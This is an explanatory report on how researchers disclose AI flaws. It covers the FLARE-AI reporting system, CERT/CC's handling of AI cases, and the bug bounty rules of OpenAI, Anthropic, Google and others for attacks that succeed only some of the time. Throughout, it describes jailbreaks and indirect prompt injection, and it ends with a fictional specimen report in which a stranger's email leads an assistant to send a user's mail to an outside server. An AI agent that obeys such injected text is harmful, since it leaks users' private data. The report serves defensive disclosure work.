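Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a separate disclosure process for AI flaws because the process for software vulnerabilities did not suit such flaws. One of the three, Avijit Ghosh, later helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released in mid-2026. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, to 53. Developers told the team they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name.

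A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30, including the type of flaw, the possible harm and the policy it may violate.

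A researcher can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing it, or choose recipients from a list of AI developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinating bodies. The list is meant for flaws that affect several vendors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, so when a researcher tells one vendor, the others usually don't find out.

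FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including behavior that varies. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy, and an attack that succeeds 30% of the time meets that definition. Details of the version and access route also help a recipient recreate the conditions. But FLARE-AI only delivers reports, and each recipient judges them by its own rules. A vendor that rejects attacks it cannot reproduce can also reject a report from FLARE-AI, so the researcher should still include the number of attempts and successes.

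There is little evidence of use so far. In the summer of 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and some of the security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The team changed the form in response to their comments, but left the effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future work. When the system launched, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

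### Whether CERT/CC takes AI cases

FLARE-AI can route reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), among other places, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. CERT/CC, which is part of the university, helps researchers and vendors agree on how to repair and publish flaws. It accepts AI cases, including jailbreaks that many bounty programs exclude.

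CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on products from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CERT/CC considered each technique low in severity on its own, but thought the shared weakness made them more serious. It notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025 and published 50 days later. X, which makes Grok, had 17 days' notice.

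CERT/CC said that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but it published only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek said that its model had invented the system prompt in the researcher's example, and that the flaw was an ordinary jailbreak, not a defect in the architecture. Publicizing a flaw through an outside coordinator therefore does not force the vendor to agree that it matters.

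CERT/CC also handles flaws in single products. It has published a note on The Librarian, an email and document assistant whose internal tools gave users access they should not have had. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* also lists a flaw from September 2026 in Seer, an AI feature of the software company Sentry.

A disputed ruling is a less certain case. The conditions in CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* include a flaw that affects several vendors, a vendor that stops replying for about two weeks, and a critical flaw that a vendor has fixed without documenting it. The unannounced fix in Claude Code that Guan complained about might meet the last condition if CERT/CC considered the flaw critical. A case where the vendor replied promptly but disagreed with the researcher fits less well. CERT/CC aims to respond within three days, so a researcher who asks should not have to wait long.

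On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, researchers are asked to give the version tested, the conditions an attack needs, and a demonstration "if possible", so they can report a flaw that appears on only some tries. Since 17 November 2026, researchers who want action from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that sponsors CERT/CC, have had to use its new portal, VINCE-NT.

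CERT/CC pays no bounty and normally publishes after 45 days, even if the vendor has no patch. A researcher who has already reported the flaw through a platform may violate the platform's confidentiality terms by reporting it to CERT/CC too. Bugcrowd's terms forbid sharing confidential information with any third party. HackerOne makes an exception for legally protected disclosures to agencies, but CERT/CC belongs to a university, and it is unclear whether the exception covers it.

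## How programs changed their submission requirements

Researchers would have less reason to appeal or publish if they and the triager could find in a program's rules what evidence is needed for an attack that works only some of the time. Until recently, few programs had such rules. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of 264 AI vendors mentioned AI in their policies, and traced how those policies had changed since 2018.

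### 205 changes in seven years

The team took its 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. It looked for each vendor's policy on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, and through search engines, and found 168 documents. The researchers extracted 422 passages from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI and sorted them by theme. Two of them sorted the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. To date the changes, they compared archived copies of the policy pages and the platforms' change logs.

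One study found 205 AI-related changes to bug bounty policies by 46 vendors. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection in June 2020. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. Of all the changes, 38% were to what programs accept and 19% were to what they exclude. Because the study sorts changes by the part of the policy they affect, its totals don't show how many programs added a rule about repeated attempts.

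Of the 33 programs that published prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list as for other flaws, nine paid more than they did for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The study also counts the main reasons vendors gave for excluding AI findings.

| Reason for exclusion | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated effect | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
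| Expected model behavior | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues acceptable for a language model |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes what "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk in exchange for ease of use |
| Impossible to patch | 2 | OpenAI excludes what "cannot be fixed directly" |

The five vendors are only about one in ten of those that mention AI, but the count probably understates the problem. Many programs have a general rule that a triager must be able to reproduce a report, and it applies to AI findings even if the AI section doesn't repeat it. Reproducibility can also count in a report's favor, since four of the nine vendors that most actively encourage AI reports make exceptions to their exclusions when a flaw is reproducible or comes with a strong demonstration.

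The study's data ended in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the changes that matter most for attacks that work only sometimes. Ten vendors also ran private programs whose rules outsiders can't read.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI (2023) opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023 through Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. According to TechTarget, the rules at launch excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. On its Bugcrowd page, OpenAI explained that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It told researchers to report them through a separate form, which paid nothing, and not through Bugcrowd.

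That reasoning suits jailbreaks better than indirect prompt injection, where the application often has a specific defect to fix. In principle, the exception for a verifiable effect covered those cases, but OpenAI introduced the exclusions with a warning in capital letters and gave the exception half a sentence. The page still had this wording in November 2025, when PromptArmor reported the leak through OpenAI's log viewer, though it may not be why Bugcrowd closed that report.

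The old page also had a useful rule about code execution. ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox, which OpenAI considers an intended feature. Researchers who claimed to have escaped the sandbox had to send the computer's description of its own operating system. The page showed what that description looks like from inside the sandbox, so a triager could compare the two even if the escape worked only once. The check isn't perfect, because a model can make up the description.

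On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful behavior that may not count as a security vulnerability. It accepts prompt injections in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the behavior reproduces at least 50% of the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the flaw must also be in the design or implementation of a current product and be fixable through a clear set of steps. Any victim accounts must be the researcher's own test accounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500.

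Under the 50% rule, a triager can't properly close a report because of one failed attempt, since an attack that just meets the threshold fails on the first try half the time. The threshold excludes weaker attacks that could still harm many people, but it is more useful than requiring only that a finding be "reproducible."

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make, whether each must start in a new conversation, or whose count decides if the two sides disagree. A researcher with five successes in ten tries and a triager with four in ten would reach opposite conclusions about whether the same attack qualifies. The required success rate also applies only to prompt injection. ITPro and SecurityWeek both report that issues in the program must be "consistently reproducible", and when an agent takes a harmful action without injected text, a triager has to decide what "consistently"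 means.

The other major change lets OpenAI's staff move a report between the safety and security programs. Under the old rules, a researcher who chose the wrong channel had to start again. An injection that leaks data could plausibly go to either program, so transfers remove a common reason for closing a valid report as out of scope, but only if the report reaches OpenAI. The announcement names OpenAI's own teams as the triagers, but Bugcrowd hosts the program, and it is unclear whether its staff screen reports first, which is the stage where PromptArmor's report was lost.

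The public program still excludes jailbreaks, as well as content problems without a demonstrated effect. OpenAI still holds that a bounty should pay for something it can fix, but it now accepts that some problems involving a model meet that condition. The drawback is that the researcher has to propose clear steps for the fix, which may be hard for someone who can show that an agent leaks mail but doesn't know how the product is built.

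### One prompt and a fixed set of questions

OpenAI had tried another approach to variable behavior seven months before the 50% rule. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) invited vetted researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a chat with no earlier messages and without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find such a prompt and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

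OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, cut the test to five questions and limited it to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The prize for one prompt stayed at $25,000, but the listing no longer mentions a prize for several.

Passing a fixed test takes a more reliable prompt than it may seem to. If a prompt succeeds on each question independently and with the same probability, its chance of passing the whole test in one run is that probability raised to the power of the number of questions.

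| Chance of success on each question | Chance of clearing ten questions | Chance of clearing five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

A prompt that would easily meet a 50% rule on any one question would almost never succeed on ten in a row. This treats the questions as independent, which is only roughly right because a prompt that gets one answer probably gets similar ones too, but the pattern should hold. Neither announcement limits the number of runs, so a researcher with a weak prompt could in theory keep trying until one run succeeded. At a 50% success rate per question, passing the five-question test would take about 32 runs on average. OpenAI would then have to decide whether a lucky run counts.

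This design avoids several disputes. The researcher knows in advance which model to attack and what counts as success. Every run starts from an empty conversation, so earlier messages can't explain a different result. Duplicates are easy to define because only the first complete success wins the main prize. Someone at OpenAI still has to judge whether an answer is correct and detailed enough, and outsiders can't check those judgments because a confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings.

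The test doesn't transfer directly to prompt injection, where the harm is an action and the attacker isn't the user. A vendor could adapt it by publishing a test mailbox that contains a secret phrase and paying for any message that extracts the phrase in an agreed number of fresh sessions. Researchers and triagers would then be testing the same setup, so differences in accounts, memory or mailbox contents couldn't explain a failed retest.

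### Dated changes at Anthropic and Notion

HackerOne stores dated versions of each program's policy, so outsiders can see which rules applied on the day a triager closed a report. The table lists the changes at Anthropic and Notion that affect AI findings or the evidence for them.

| Date | Program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | Anthropic | Researchers must test from a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their requests |
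| 14 February 2025 | Anthropic | Researchers should report a flaw shared by several AI services to each one separately |
| 12 November 2025 | Notion | Researchers should send inappropriate AI responses to the model's vendor |
| 24 November 2025 | Notion | Disputes over closed reports may go only to HackerOne mediation |
| 16 December 2025 | Notion | Hidden characters that alter AI responses are in scope if the researcher shows a security effect |
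| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Every report needs a working demonstration, and Anthropic may close AI-written false positives as Not Applicable |
| 7 May 2026 | Anthropic | The disclosure program closes and its reports move to the public bounty, with new exclusions |

Neither company sets a success rate or a number of attempts in any of these versions. The oldest change, which Anthropic (2026) has kept through every later revision, helps most with an unreliable attack. If a researcher's account and requests carry their HackerOne name and the report reaches Anthropic, its engineers can find the original attempt in their logs instead of trying to repeat it. Anthropic says in its public bounty rules that the name is to help it "investigate and confirm" reports.

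Anthropic was slower to change its exclusions. When Rehberger reported the leak through Claude's Files API in October 2025, the disclosure policy excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" along with the content of prompts and responses. Prompt injection is adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, so a triager could have applied the exclusion to his report in good faith. Anthropic reversed its decision to exclude the report within days but kept the policy wording for another six months.

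The bounty rules of May 2026 are clearer and no longer include the broad phrase about adversarial testing. They cover flaws in Anthropic's "infrastructure and code" and exclude issues with what the model writes, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Under these rules the Files API leak should be in scope, because the sandbox allowed the connection. But the rules neither accept nor exclude prompt injection by name, so a triager still has to decide whether a hijacked agent is a problem of code or of content. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence to say that data leaks through injection are in scope, as it told Rehberger.

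Two other provisions reduce arguments over known issues. Anthropic says it is working on a general fix for bypasses of the prompt that asks Claude Code users to approve a command, and that it will probably close reports covered by the fix as duplicates. This is much narrower than Google's entry on data leaks in Antigravity, but researchers still can't see what the fix will cover. If a bypass survives it, as LayerX said happened with Claude's Chrome extension, the earlier duplicate ruling will look wrong.

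Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. This payment falls between a full bounty and an unpaid closure, and it suits cases where the vendor responds that users should have known about a risk. It could also become a cheap way to settle a report that deserved a fix.

Notion's history suggests that better wording may not prevent bad rulings. Its policy already covered leaks like the one PromptArmor reported, and Notion added hidden characters to the scope eight days before that report. HackerOne's team closed the report anyway. Notion's next revision, in February 2026, did not change the AI rules, presumably because they had not been the problem. Notion may have changed its instructions to HackerOne privately, but its public rules protect researchers no better against the same mistake than before.

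Notion refers complaints about inappropriate responses to its model vendors, which include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties, so the complaints end up at an email address or a feedback form. Notion also refers harmless leaks of a system prompt to the vendors, which makes little sense because Notion presumably wrote the prompt and the vendor can't change it.

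When several researchers report the same flaw, both companies pay only for the first report, "provided that it can be fully reproduced". If one researcher's attack fails on the triager's retest and another researcher later sends a more reliable version, the second researcher appears to earn the bounty. Both companies also pay only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Since November 2025, Notion has opted out of nine of HackerOne's recommended standards, including those on widespread flaws and on chains of flaws, so HackerOne's more generous guidance on those points does not apply to its program.

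### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In October 2023, Google published a table of AI attack scenarios showing whether each was in scope (Google, 2023). It excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, and any issue Google already knew about. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. That is similar to the rate across Google's other programs, so AI reports were apparently no worse than the rest.

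Google also had a separate abuse program that, unlike OpenAI's original bounty, accepted problems with no single fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", so the company should limit how widely people can exploit a feature instead of removing it. It was hard to decide which AI findings belonged in that program. In TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google employees admit that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" and that the handling of abuse issues had caused confusion.

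In October 2025 Google opened an AI bug bounty program with eight categories and a single reward table for security and abuse. The most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, although Google still wants to hear about them. TechRadar, however, lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities the program covers. Both are probably describing the same rule, under which an injection can earn a reward if it alters or leaks a victim's data, but not if it only changes what the model writes.

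Sorting by effect removes much of the argument over whether "prompt injection" is a vulnerability. It did not change the rule on known issues, which Google gave as its reason for closing Mindgard's Antigravity report a month later. Researchers can now tell more easily whether a type of harm is in scope, but not whether Google will say it already knew about the issue.

Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study by Piao and colleagues. Most of its changes concerned rewards, and it has a separate severity table for AI flaws. For one type of attack, Microsoft requires a "deterministic" output, which, read literally, would exclude an attack that works nine times in ten. ITPro reports that Microsoft has since decided to cover all its products, including some that had no bounty before, as well as third-party code. This should reduce the number of reports closed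 as out of scope, but it doesn't help a triager who tries an attack and sees it fail.

Meta's wording is closer to what triagers need because "consistently" implies more than one attempt, but it gives no number. A triager would probably reject the email assistant's leak if it succeeded three times in ten, and could justify accepting or rejecting it at six in ten. OpenAI uses the same word and adds a percentage for injections, which is a clear improvement even for researchers who think the percentage is too high.

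### Rules against low-quality reports

Many programs tightened their requirements in the spring of 2026 for a different reason, a surge in bad submissions. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor reports written by AI. The maker of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had suspended its paid bounty in January. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its own in April.

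Google changed two of its programs. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google's open-source software program will require higher-quality proof because some AI-written reports made up how to trigger a flaw. For Chrome, Google now prefers short reports that contain only a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the bug) and the material needed to validate it, according to SecurityWeek. It also cut the standard Chrome rewards. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google gives extra consideration to reports with a suggested fix and expects its total payments to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million.

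GitHub made similar changes in May. In *Raising the bar*, it asks newcomers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting anything, and says that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. It also changed how it rewards findings that are not exploitable but lead to an improvement. In *How bug bounty sharpens one researcher’s security skills*, GitHub says that further changes are meant to make it easier for researchers to work with its team.

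These rules make sense for ordinary software. A file that crashes a browser will usually crash it again, so a triager who runs the file and sees no crash has some evidence against the report. Google's changes apply to Chrome, Android and open-source code, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not covering language models.

The same demand causes difficulty when an AI vendor applies it to its own products, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A researcher whose attack works three times in ten has a working demonstration, but a triager who sees it fail once may now close the report as an AI-written false positive instead of asking for more information. Under a rule written for variable behavior rather than to stop spam, the triager would try the attack again.

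Anti-spam rules may still help indirectly with unreliable attacks. GitHub promises good researchers faster responses as poor reports decline, and a triager with a shorter queue has more time to retry an attack. The preference for suggested fixes also helps, because proposing a fix makes the researcher look for a defect in the ordinary software around the model, which a triager can often test directly.

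### A specimen report on the email assistant

A researcher can meet most of these requirements by reporting counts, conditions and outside evidence. The sample report below concerns the assistant that reads mail from strangers. The original message succeeded in three of ten tries, and the researcher has since revised it to work more often. The product details, dates and counts are fictional. A real report would also attach the text of the message.

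| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger's email can make the assistant send a user's mail summary to an outside server |
| Version and date | Web version 4.2, with the assistant set to "Standard"; tested on 12 October 2026 between 09:10 and 12:40 UTC |
| Accounts | Both belong to the researcher. The victim's account has a paid plan, default settings, no stored memory and 12 test emails. The attacker's account can only send mail. |
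| Steps | Send the attached message to the victim. Open a new conversation in the victim's account and ask for the daily summary. Wait five minutes, then check the server log. Repeat in a new conversation. |
| Success criterion | The researcher's server receives a request containing a code phrase from one of the other test emails. The assistant's own description of what it did does not count. |
| Result | 11 successes in 20 fresh sessions (55%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 74%) |
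| Failures | Six normal summaries with no request to the server, two summaries that warned the user about the message, and one request that contained invented text without the code phrase |
| Not counted | One session that ended in a server error before the assistant read any mail; the researcher ran another in its place |
| Comparison | Ten sessions without the attacker's message produced no requests |
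| Conversation identifiers | An attached file lists the identifier, start time and result of all 31 sessions, with the server log |
| Effect | Anyone who knows a user's address can learn what other people have written to that user. The user only has to ask for a summary. |
| Proposed fix | Require the user's approval before the assistant contacts an unknown server. To test this without the model, call the assistant's web tool directly with an unknown address and check that it waits for approval. |

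The title describes the effect, in keeping with Thacker's argument about root causes. The effect also shows that the victim and attacker are different people, which answers the usual objection that the researcher only attacked their own session.

The researcher chose the final wording before the first of the 20 sessions and included every session that followed. Trying many wordings and reporting the best count usually overstates the success rate. If 20 messages each worked 30% of the time and the researcher tried each one ten times, at least one would probably succeed six or more times by luck. Restarting the count after choosing the wording avoids this.

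If the true rate is 55%, a triager needs only four tries for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. Eight tries are enough even at 34%, the bottom of the interval. The triager might not have to repeat the attack at all if the vendor can look up the 20 conversations by their identifiers and compare them with the server log. Without the code phrase to rule out the one request with invented text, a researcher would have claimed 12 successes instead of 11.

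The specimen meets OpenAI's 50% rule by the researcher's count, but it could still fail a triager's check. If the true rate is 55% and the triager requires five successes in ten tries, it has about a one in four chance of failing. Under Meta's wording, a triager could reject it because an attack that fails in nine of 20 sessions isn't consistent. Notion asks for data leaking out of the workspace, so the specimen would fit its rules well. To avoid such differences, a program could publish a form with these fields and say how many attempts its triagers will make.

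The list of failures is useful again after the repair, because the vendor needs the original success rate to judge whether the fix made a difference.
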